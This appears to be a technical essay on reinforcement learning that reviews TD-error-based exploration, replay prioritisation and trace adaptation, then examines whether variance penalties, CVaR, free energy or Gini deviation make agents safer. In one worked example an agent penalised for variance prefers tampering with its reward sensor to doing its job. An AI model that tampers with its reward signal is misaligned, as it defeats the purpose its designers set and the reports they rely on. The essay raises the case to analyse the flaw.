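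If every reward were the same and Q had learned this perfectly, there would be no TD error for Qx to use as a signal for exploration. But neural networks rarely generalise that well. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained small networks to output 0 on two intervals of the number line, the outputs drifted away from 0 outside those intervals. Unfamiliar states therefore tend to produce TD errors even where there is no reward, and QXplore then behaves like a novelty-seeking method.

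Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared QXplore with occasional random actions and with random network distillation (RND), which rewards visits to unfamiliar states. They used five simulated control tasks, with five runs each. In one, a two-legged runner received no reward until it had moved 5 units forward, and QXplore and RND did about equally well. In three others, a robot arm had to move an object to a target that changed between episodes. RND did better than chance only in the easiest of these, while QXplore did much better overall. The researchers think that TD errors led the agent to discover how the reward depended on the target, which novelty alone doesn't reveal. QXplore also did clearly better in a version of the runner task where the runner lost 1 point per step after leaving the start until it reached a large reward. On three Atari games, it did modestly better in one and about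 equally well in the other two.

A further test on the runner task used the signed error as Qx's reward, so that only better-than-expected outcomes counted as good. This worked, but much less well. Signed errors would avoid the trap at B, where they average zero. But with fixed state values, the discounted sum of signed errors equals the return minus the starting estimate, so an explorer that maximised it would be maximising the ordinary return. QXplore's errors assume the best next action, not the one the explorer takes, so the objective is the ordinary return plus a bonus for actions that Q rates poorly.

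Late in training, Qx began to stop just short of the runner's reward threshold or jump back and forth across it, even though Q already collected the reward reliably. The rewards in this task have no noise, but the network probably couldn't represent the sudden jump in reward exactly, so errors can persist in a deterministic environment too. The tests don't show what QXplore would do at B because none of the control tasks had random rewards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe their exploration as "risky", in contrast to Gehring and Precup's, and consider it poorly suited to tasks where failures have real consequences unless the designer adds constraints.

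### Three causes of instability

QXplore chose actions by searching over candidates, because a version with a separate actor network tended to settle on poor policies. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo identify three reasons why maximising TD errors is unstable. Their method, Stable Error-seeking Exploration (SEE), addresses each of them.

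One cause is that the explorer collects data in states the main policy never visits, and deep off-policy learning works badly when the data differ too much from what the policy would collect. SEE therefore mixes the two policies when it acts. In each state, both policies propose an action, and SEE uses each policy's own value estimates to calculate its advantage, which is how much better its action is than the other policy's. SEE then picks one of the two actions at random, with a higher probability for the one with the larger advantage. If the main policy's advantage is 2 and the explorer's is 1, SEE follows the main policy 62% of the time. If every reward were ten times as large, it would do so more than 99% of the time, so the amount of exploration depends on the scale of the rewards.

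Another cause is that the explorer's reward is never negative, which gives it a reason not to finish an episode. Suppose reaching the goal gives a TD error of 5 and ends the episode, while wandering about gives an error of 1 per step. With a discount of 0.99, wandering forever is worth 100 to the explorer. SEE replaces the sum of future errors with the largest single one, discounted by how far away it is. The target for the explorer's value Δ becomes

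max(|δ|, γ maxₐ Δ(S′, a))

Reaching the goal is then worth 5 and wandering only 1.

The last cause is that the errors change as the main learner improves, so the explorer's rewards shift for reasons it cannot observe. SEE also gives the explorer's value network the main network's outputs for 16 probe states and actions, and adjusts these probes during training. The explorer's network can then learn how the errors depend on the main network's current predictions.

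Griesbach and D'Eramo added SEE to two standard actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3, and tested them on eight simulated tasks. Each task had one version with frequent informative rewards, one with a reward only at the goal, and one with a reward only at the goal plus a penalty for every action. They did 20 runs per version without retuning any settings. SEE made little difference with frequent rewards, helped somewhat with rare ones, and helped a lot when actions were penalized. In a pendulum task with action penalties, no run of plain SAC reached the goal. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, SEE didn't help even with the harder rewards.

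When Griesbach and D'Eramo removed the remedies one at a time, mixing the policies mattered most. The case for the maximum update is weaker, since it lowered performance on the pendulum and hurt TD3 when rewards were rare. SEE also roughly doubles the computation. They did not compare SEE with QXplore or other exploration methods, so the results show an improvement only over the base algorithms.

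SEE doesn't solve the problem at B, where the largest error ahead is always 10. Griesbach and D'Eramo acknowledge that random rewards may trap the explorer. Random transitions can trap it too, since the errors at A stay at ±1.8 even though the reward there is always 0.

### Choosing which experiences to replay

The same problem arises when an agent decides what to learn from. Many agents use experience replay, storing their transitions in a memory and training on samples from it. Prioritized experience replay (Schaul et al., 2016) samples a transition more often when its TD error δ is large, with probability proportional to |δ| raised to a power such as 0.7.

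Suppose the memory holds one transition from B and one from F, and the agent has visited F 22 times. The errors are about 10 for B and 1 for F, so the agent replays B five times as often, although it could probably learn more from F by now. The standard correction gives frequently replayed transitions less weight in each update. This reduces the bias in the values, but the agent still uses most of its updates on noise.

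*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (UPER) replaces the TD error with an estimate of how much the agent can learn from a transition. If the agent's uncertainty about a mean has variance P and a single observation has noise variance N, then for bell-curve distributions the information gained from that observation is

½ log(1 + P/N)

UPER estimates P and N with an ensemble in which each member predicts a set of quantiles of the return, the levels below which given fractions of returns fall. To estimate N, it averages each quantile over the members and takes the variance across the averaged quantiles. To estimate P, it adds the members' disagreement to the squared distance between the observed target and the ensemble's average prediction. It includes the distance because all members can agree on a wrong prediction, for instance if they start out identical.

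This estimate of P still contains noise, because the target is a single random outcome. At B, once the agent has learned everything, the average prediction is 0 and the target always differs from it by 10, so the estimate is 100 instead of 0. Dividing by N limits the effect of this error. The table ignores disagreement among the members and assumes a spread of 0.25 at F, where the agent is still learning.

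| Transition | TD error | Estimated P | Estimated N | Priority in UPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, fully learned | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.35 |
| E (±1), fully learned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| F, partly learned | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

UPER thus gives all fully learned noisy states about the same moderate priority, however noisy they are, and now ranks F above B. The leftover noise may also help explain why using the estimate of P directly as the priority worked poorly. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, who developed UPER, explain this differently, saying that the size of the uncertainty doesn't show how easily the agent can reduce it.

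The simplest test of UPER had five actions with the same average reward of 2 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Replay by TD error repeatedly selected the noisiest action and neglected the steadiest. Over ten runs, UPER's estimates were more accurate, and about as good as those of an agent that used its true errors to choose what to replay. In a grid with noisy squares near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, replay by TD error concentrated on the noisy squares, while UPER replayed more from the later part of the route and learned faster. Replay by TD error still did better than uniform sampling in the grid.

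On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, UPER had a higher median score relative to humans than the alternatives throughout training. In the most informative comparison, which kept the ten-member ensemble and changed only the priority, UPER's priority did better than TD error, estimated ignorance alone and uniform sampling. But Carrasco-Davis and colleagues used five of the games to tune UPER's learning rate, an optimiser setting and the exponent on the priority, and those settings may not be the best for the other priorities. For a smaller test with C51, they chose five games where earlier work suggested that TD-error replay was unhelpful or harmful. UPER did better than TD-error replay in four of the five, with two runs each.

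### Setting the randomness of choice

Variance can also determine how randomly an agent acts. Under the softmax rule, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. With two actions worth 0 and 4, it picks the better one 98% of the time at τ = 1 and 51% of the time at τ = 100. Sakaguchi and Takano set the temperature using their estimate built from squared TD errors. They treated a low estimate as a sign that the agent's values were reliable, so the agent would explore while its errors were large and act more consistently as they shrank.

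This works at F, where the squared error starts at 100 and falls towards zero. It works less well when the errors come from chance. Suppose an agent can choose between the gamble at B and a certain payment of 4, has exact estimates of both values, and sets the temperature τ to the average squared TD error of its choices. If it starts by choosing each half the time, it settles at taking the gamble about 48% of the time, even though the gamble is worth 4 less. Each gamble still produces a large error, which keeps the temperature high. Using the square root of the average squared error, which is in the same units as the values, lowers the share of gambles to about a third.

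### Choosing λ for each state

White and White (2016), in *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*, use variance in almost the opposite way, making the agent rely more on its current value estimates when variance is high. They choose λ separately for each state. This parameter sets how much the λ-return relies on actual outcomes instead of estimates.

Let e be the error in the estimated value of the next state, and σ² the variance of the return from there. If the agent uses the full return after the next state, the part of the target's mean squared error that depends on λ is proportional to

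(1 − λ)²e² + λ²σ²

This is smallest when

λ = e² / (e² + σ²)

| Next state | Estimated value | e² | σ² | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At C the actual return is always 4, so the agent should ignore its wrong estimate. At B a single return is so noisy that an estimate off by 1 is a far better guide. If the estimate is off by 10, averaging it with the return gives half the mean squared error of either alone.

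The agent doesn't know e or σ², so it has to learn the mean and variance of the return alongside its ordinary values. White and White use VTD to learn the variance. They report that their method was consistently among the best in three settings, on-policy and off-policy, while any fixed λ did well in some and badly in others.

Zhao, Luan and colleagues (2019), in *META-Learning State-based Eligibility Traces for More Sample-Efficient Policy Evaluation*, raise two objections to the formula. It assumes that λ is 1 in every state after the next one, so its target differs from the one the agent uses. The λ chosen for one state also affects the targets of earlier states, so a large change that helps in one state can do harm in others.

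Their method, META, instead moves each λ a small step in the direction that reduces the error of the actual λ-return, which requires the variance of the λ-return as well as its mean. Frequently visited states receive more of these steps, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the steps together reduce the target error averaged over all states, provided the values change slowly. Each step is approximate because its calculation assumes that the reward is uncorrelated with the λ-return that follows and ignores how changing λ affects the learned means and variances.

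*META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (Zhao, 2020) reports significant improvements and less sensitivity to the learning rate in tests on a ring of states, a slippery grid and a car that has to climb a hill. The grid and hill-climbing tests used 240 runs per setting. But λ stayed fixed while the agent collected the statistics, which took the first 10% of training in the grid and the first 50% in the hill-climbing task, so the method can't help early in training, when the values are worst.

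### Changes in variance as a sign of progress

Error size alone can't separate F from B, but its change over time can, because it falls at F but not at B. *StructRL* (Nowak, 2026) proposes using changes in the estimated spread of returns to track how learning moves through an environment. For each state, it records when the estimated standard deviation of the return rises most sharply. This rise is meant to mark when information about the goal reaches that state from its neighbours.

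The evidence comes from a C51 agent in a 10 × 10 grid with no randomness, where every move loses the agent 1 point. States near the goal tended to have their sharpest rise in variance earlier than distant ones, although the relationship was loose. Once the agent has learned a fixed route from each square, the true variance of the return is zero everywhere, so the signal is false variance produced by learning.

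StructRL then uses this signal to speed up learning. After a short first phase, it selects a few states whose spread rose early and whose preferred action has stopped changing. It calculates every other state's distance from them and favours moves and replayed transitions that reduce this distance. In the same grid, the agent soon found nearly optimal routes, while ordinary C51 still reached the goal only occasionally.

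This doesn't show that the variance signal was responsible. Nowak acknowledges that the timing is unreliable after the 10 to 30 episodes of the first phase, so the selection also used other information, including rewards. A simpler rule that selected states with a large positive r + γV(s′) − V(s) also found states near the goal, though often too few. Nowak describes the method as model-free, but it calculates shortest paths through the grid and simulates where each action would lead, advantages that ordinary C51 lacks. A fairer test would give both agents the same map and change only how they choose the starting states.

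The signal would also be harder to interpret in an environment with random outcomes. The estimated spread at B can rise because the agent is discovering the gamble, so the time of the sharpest rise would depend on when the agent first visited B as well as on B's distance from a goal. Nowak calls the grid result a proof of concept and leaves random environments to future work.

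## When low variance makes an agent safer and when it does not

A variance penalty makes an agent's returns more predictable, and much of the work on such penalties presents this as making agents safer. Jain and colleagues define safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, in particular by visiting undesirable states less often during learning. They reason that choices with a high TD-error variance have uncertain values and make the return vary, so an agent in a safety-critical application should learn to avoid them. The conclusion that an agent with less variable returns is safer depends on four premises.

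1. Anything people want to avoid lowers the agent's reward.
2. Behaviour that risks harm has more variable returns than behaviour that doesn't.
3. The agent has met enough of this variation to estimate it.
4. The weight ψ trades return against variance in the way the designer wants.

If the first and third premises hold, low variance does limit large losses. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that the chance of a return at least t below its mean is at most

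σ² / (σ² + t²)

With a variance of 25, a return 100 below the mean therefore has a probability of at most about 1 in 400, which is a weak guarantee. Lowering this bound to one in a million would require a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue that some harms don't belong in the return. In a chemical plant the return corresponds to yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to reflect the harm from an explosion when human lives are at stake. A designer could give the agent a large negative reward for an explosion, but would still not know how likely an explosion was under the learned policy.

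The main test shows how poorly variance can measure danger. An agent controls the outflow of a tank for 16 steps while the inflow varies at random. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and a target of 0.8. The tank level has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Leaving this range ends the episode but carries no penalty.

An agent that always chooses an outflow of 0.8 gets the highest possible return, 0, in every episode, so the variance of its return is zero. Yet with Geibel and Wysotzki's inflow figures, the level after four steps averages 0.74 and is above 0.75 in about 30% of runs. No penalty on the variance of the return would change this policy.

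Rewards can also be wrong. Jain and colleagues list misspecified rewards and corrupted reward channels among the reasons a reward-maximising agent may behave badly. A variance penalty is calculated from the same reward signal, so it has the same fault and may make the behaviour worse. Suppose doing a job properly gives a return with mean 10 and variance 25, while tampering with the reward sensor gives a steady 8. An agent with no penalty does the job. If the agent subtracts ψ = 0.1 times the variance, the job scores 7.5 and tampering still scores 8, so it tampers with the sensor.

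### Two gambles that variance ranks badly

Even if the reward includes every harm, variance is an unreliable guide to which choice is more dangerous. Compare a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100, with no gain or loss otherwise, and a fair bet of ±5. The first has a mean of −0.1 and a variance of

0.001 × 100² − 0.1² = 9.99

The bet has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. With ψ = 0.1, the possible catastrophe scores −0.1 − 0.999 = −1.10 and the bet scores −2.5, so the agent chooses the action that can lose 100. Without the penalty, it would have chosen the bet, which has the higher mean.

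Penalizing variance also penalizes good surprises. An equal chance of 0 or +10 is never worse than a certain 0 and is better half the time. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so its score, the mean minus ψ times the variance, is 5 − 25ψ. If ψ is above 0.2, the score is negative and the agent chooses the certain 0. For an equal chance of 0 or x, the score is x/2 − ψx²/4. With ψ = 0.1, the score rises until the prize x reaches 10 and then falls. It is negative for any prize above 20, so the agent again chooses the certain 0.

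An obvious fix is to penalise only outcomes below zero, by the average of their squares. The chance of +10 then carries no penalty, but the first case barely improves. The average squared loss is 10 for the possible catastrophe and 12.5 for the bet, so at ψ = 0.1 the agent still prefers the possible catastrophe, which scores −1.10 against −1.25 for the bet.

Low variance can also make an unsafe policy look safe, because certain failure has no variance. Geibel and Wysotzki used a small grid where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and nothing for entering an error state. They found that heading for the error states as fast as possible did not give a higher variance than heading for the goal. A mean-variance agent would usually still choose the goal, but only because the goal has a higher expected return.

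### Disasters the agent has not met

The calculations so far used the true variance, but an agent has to estimate it from the TD errors it has seen. An agent that has taken the first gamble 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never having lost. If it has never lost and its value estimates started at zero, all its TD errors have been zero, and it cannot tell the gamble from a certain payoff of 0.

Even after the robot has experienced the loss once, its variance estimate can become too low again. Suppose the value estimate is exact and the direct variance estimator uses a step size of 0.01. The loss raises the variance estimate from nearly 0 to about 100, ten times the true variance, and each later visit without a loss lowers it by 1%. After about 230 such visits, the estimate is below the true variance again. In the long run, it is correct on average but too low nearly four-fifths of the time.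 If the loss destroys the robot, it can't use what it learned in later decisions.

Training in a simulator, where disasters do no damage, can help with disasters that the designer thought to include and that occur often enough in training. Adding a measure of the agent's ignorance, such as the posterior variance, at least distinguishes an untried action from a safe one. But after 1,000 uneventful trials, most such measures would be low too, unless the agent's initial assumptions allowed for a rare large loss.

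### Setting the weight and keeping to the plan

In the first case, no value of ψ makes the agent accept small bets and also be very careful about large losses. If ψ is above about 0.0067, the agent prefers the possible catastrophe to the ±5 bet. If ψ is lower, it prefers the bet, but to avoid the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100 it will then give up at most 0.17, little more than the expected loss of 0.1.

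The right weight is also hard to find in practice. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a maze. The shorter route to the goal crosses a square whose reward is −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids that square, and its return never varies. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 does not change the return variance of either route, but three methods that penalise return variance found the longer route less often over ten runs after the increase. Their gradient estimates contain squared returns, so a larger goal reward makes learning noisier. A fourth method, which penalises the variance of single rewards, found the longer route when the goal reward was 20 but failed when it was 40, because the goal reward itself adds to that variance.

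Even with the intended weight, the agent may not carry out a cautious plan. We have already seen a mean-variance agent plan to refuse a payment and then take it, and the same inconsistency can lead an agent to gamble after planning not to. Suppose an episode ends with 0 half the time. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state where it can either take 0 or gamble, with equal chances of +10 and −2. There is no discounting, and ψ = 0.1.

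- From the start, planning to gamble gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 22, for a score of −0.2. Planning to refuse scores 0, so the agent plans to refuse.
- Once it reaches the choice, the gamble has a mean of 4 and a variance of 36, for a score of 0.4. The agent now gambles.

Someone who checked the plan at the start would have approved an agent that never loses. An agent whose policy stays fixed after training keeps to its plan, so the problem concerns agents that keep learning or replan in each state.

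### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a learning rule that multiplies positive TD errors (results better than expected) by 1 − κ and negative ones (results worse than expected) by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 0 this is ordinary TD learning. As κ approaches 1, the learned value approaches that of the worst outcome.

At state B, the gamble of ±10, the value settles where the weighted errors balance:

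(1 − κ)(10 − V) = (1 + κ)(10 + V)

so V(B) = −10κ. With κ = 0.5, the agent values B at −5. It values the chance of 0 or +10 at 5(1 − κ) = 2.5, and since this is above zero for every κ below 1, the rule repairs the second case. Changing the units of reward doesn't change the agent's choices either, which removes the scaling problem of ψ.

In the first case, the agent still chooses the possible catastrophe when κ = 0.5, because it values that option at −0.30 and the ±5 bet at −2.5. It avoids the possible catastrophe only if κ is below about 0.02, where the rule has little effect, or above about 0.96. At 0.96 it multiplies positive TD errors by 0.04, so its value estimates recover very slowly from one bad outcome. The rule also cannot help with harms that the reward leaves out. When Geibel and Wysotzki tried it on the tank, the agent learned to choose an outflow of 0.8 everywhere, and changing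 κ made no difference.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) extends the idea by applying a utility function to the TD error, a curve that can treat gains and losses differently. In effect, this changes both the rewards and the transition probabilities the agent responds to. The paper proves that a version of Q-learning using this method converges, and reports that it fits people's choices significantly better than standard Q-learning. Researchers still use the simpler rule, with separate step sizes for positive and negative errors, to describe human learning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes one such model.

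Ortega (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, calls Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule a heuristic, because it has no formal link to an older measure of risk, the free energy:

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

A negative β makes the agent avoid risk. If returns are normally distributed, the free energy equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so β = −0.2 corresponds to ψ = 0.1. Ortega gives a TD rule for this case. For other distributions, the free energy and the mean-variance measure can differ greatly. With β = −0.2, the free energy is −2.2 for the ±5 bet and −65 for the possible catastrophe, because the exponential weights the rare loss very heavily.

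That weight makes the free energy very hard to estimate. The estimate from 100 outcomes is 0 if the loss never appears in the sample and −77 if it appears once. Panda and colleagues add that the value function can grow exponentially with the risk parameter, and that the parameter can't be directly interpreted as a penalty on variance.

### The worst outcomes and the typical gap

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At a level of 1%, the worst 1% of outcomes of the first gamble are a loss of 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is −10. The ±5 bet has a CVaR of −5, so the agent takes the bet. The agent's preference switches at a level of 2%. At 5%, for example, the first gamble has a CVaR of −2, and the agent accepts it again.

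CVaR averages only the worst outcomes and ignores the rest. For any level up to 50%, an even chance of 0 or +10 has a CVaR of 0, the same as a certain 0. The agent no longer refuses the better option, but it has no reason to choose it. CVaR also needs a lot of data, since 1,000 episodes contain only ten in the worst 1%. It is still inconsistent over time. If half of all episodes end well early on, the worst tenth of all episodes is the worst fifth of the rest, so an agent that applies the 10% level again midway uses a stricter standard than it planned with.

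Luo and colleagues propose replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average distance between two independent returns, X₁ and X₂, under the same policy:

D = ½E|X₁ − X₂|

Doubling the rewards doubles D but quadruples the variance, so D is less sensitive to scale. D can also be written as a weighted average of the outcomes, with weights that rise steadily from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. Subtracting λD from the mean gives the worst outcome a weight of 1 + λ and the best a weight of 1 − λ. As long as λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so an agent will never choose a certain 0 over a gamble that yields either 0 or +10.

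The same form explains why Gini deviation doesn't help with rare disasters. When λ is at most 1, using Gini deviation can at most double the weight of a terrible outcome. The Gini deviation is 0.1 for the possible catastrophe and 2.5 for the ±5 bet, so the possible catastrophe appears about 25 times less risky than the bet, compared with 2.5 times less risky when risk is measured by variance.

| Criterion | 1-in-1,000 chance of −100 | Fair bet of ±5 | Fair chance of 0 or +10 |
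|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | −0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean minus 0.3 × variance | −3.1 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Asymmetric TD errors, κ = 0.5 | −0.3 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Free energy, β = −0.2 | −65 | −2.2 | 2.8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | −0.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

A guaranteed 0 scores 0 on every measure. Only the mean, the free energy and the 1% CVaR rank the possible catastrophe below the small bet, and only the variance penalty ranks the chance of +10 below the guaranteed 0.

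In tests, Gini deviation mainly made learning easier. Luo and colleagues used a simulated lunar lander that earned 100 for landing, plus a large random reward averaging 0 if it came down on the right. Over ten runs, none of the variance-based agents learned a reasonable policy, and most never learned to land. The Gini agent earned about as much as an agent with no penalty and landed more often on the left. On three simulated robots, it earned more than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in a region with noisy rewards. The Gini agent uses its data less efficiently because it needs 10 to 50 complete episodes for each update. These experiments measure how well agents avoid noise, not harm, because they count landings on the noisy side and time in noisy regions, where the average reward is unchanged.

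### Limiting the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability ρ(s) that an episode starting in s ends in an error state, instead of measuring spread. The designer has to specify the error states. An agent can learn ρ in the same way as a value, without discounting, by replacing the reward with a signal that is 1 when the episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. If a loss of 10 at B counts as an error, then ρ(B) = ½ and ρ(A) = ¼.

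The designer chooses the highest acceptable risk, ω. The agent maximises

ξv(s) − ρ(s)

starting with ξ = 0, which gives the least risky policy it can find. It then raises ξ in steps, giving more weight to reward, until the risk passes ω. The designer therefore sets a failure probability and not a price for variance.

This method did respond to danger in the tank. With a permitted risk of 10%, its average squared deviation from the target outflow was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method based on a mathematical model of the tank. With a permitted risk of 20%, it was 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the earlier method. These are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each policy. At its most cautious, the agent kept the tank within its limits in every test episode. This is direct evidence about failures, but 1,000 episodes without a failure show only that the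 failure rate is below about 1 in 330, with 95% confidence.

The method requires someone to know in advance which states are errors, and the agent has to enter those states during training to learn how likely they are, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real plant. The risk limit may also be impossible to meet. When the agent had to keep chemical concentrations as well as the tank level within bounds, the lowest risk it reached was 6.2%. Geibel and Wysotzki call the algorithm heuristic and cannot guarantee that it converges with the neural networks they used.

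### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional methods such as C51 learn the probabilities of different returns, so the designer can decide later whether to calculate a variance, a CVaR or any other summary from them. Rare outcomes remain the hardest to estimate. C51 also needs a fixed range of returns, and if that range stops at −50, it records a loss of 100 as a loss of 50.

Kang and Kwon (2026) report in *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* that their agent succeeded in 95% of attempts on one task and 99% on another when the range of returns went down to −200. It succeeded in none on either task when the range stopped at −100.

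Kang and Kwon mainly study offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. If the recordings mix good and bad behaviour, the same action may lead to success in some and failure in others. The agent proposes several actions, learns a distribution of returns for each and takes the one with the best score. Kang and Kwon compared ways of calculating the score while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The table shows percentage success rates on two navigation tasks, averaged over five runs, with the spread across runs in brackets.

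| Score | Maze with random teleporters | Maze with erratic recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 (7) | 84 (2) |
| Mean-variance | 46 (8) | 85 (4) |
| CVaR | 54 (16) | 2 (1) |
| Free energy | 44 (16) | 86 (4) |
| Kang and Kwon's rule | 71 (7) | 93 (3) |

Their rule gives more weight to worse outcomes. With the default setting, δ = 2, its exact form equals the expected worst result of three independent draws. They prove that this form never prefers an action whose returns are uniformly worse, which the mean-variance score does not guarantee. It would still rank the possible catastrophe (−0.3) above the ±5 bet (−3.75). The agent uses an approximation that can differ sharply from the exact form for gambles with only two outcomes, but in trained agents the two versions chose the same action in 97% of states.

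Even with the best penalty weight for each task, Kang and Kwon's variance penalty made little or no difference in the second maze, and its gain of 8 points in the first is only about as large as the spread across runs. They also chose the best level for CVaR, but it still collapsed in the second maze. This is probably because when every available action fails more often than the chosen level, the worst outcomes are all failures and CVaR is the same for all of them. Their own rule can fail in a similar way. In the second maze, its success rate fell from 94% at δ = 2 to 65% at δ = 4 and 0% at δ = 5.

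Kang and Kwon conclude that reducing the variance of the learned returns leads directly to success, but their results only partly support this. Their rule had the lowest variance and succeeded most often in each task, but the other rules don't fit this pattern. In the maze with erratic recordings, CVaR lowered the variance by 13%, yet the agent almost never succeeded. In the maze with teleporters, CVaR raised the variance by 8%, and the agent succeeded more often.

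The comparison measures how often the agent reaches the goal, not how often it falls or causes damage. Most of the benchmark tasks also have no randomness in the environment, so the variance comes mainly from the mixed recordings. Avoiding that variance steers the agent away from unreliable learning targets. Kang and Kwon warn that penalizing variance may make the agent too cautious when the environment itself is very random.

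### When consistency is the goal

In some jobs, variation itself is harmful. Panda and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes good products on average but sometimes runs unstably, which wastes material and damages equipment. They argue that variance suits such work better than CVaR because limiting it reduces the overall spread and because it matches what engineers already mean by process variability.

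The argument is exact if harm grows with the square of the distance from a target, because the expected harm is then proportional to

variance + (mean − target)²

Results above and below the target do equal damage, so penalizing both equally is correct here, although it was wrong for the chance of +10. But if the designer knows the target in advance, it is simpler to subtract the squared distance to the target from the reward at each step. The agent then has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, without the inconsistency over time. A variance penalty is more useful when the products must match one another and their exact average matters less.

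Low variance can also be useful when the buyer depends on the weakest product. In the superconducting-wire simulation, the penalty lowered the average current slightly, by 21 amperes, but made the current much steadier. As a result, the current two standard deviations below the average rose from about 229 to 290 amperes. If the currents roughly follow a bell curve, only about one measurement in 44 falls below that level, so a buyer who has to plan for nearly the worst case gains about 60 amperes.
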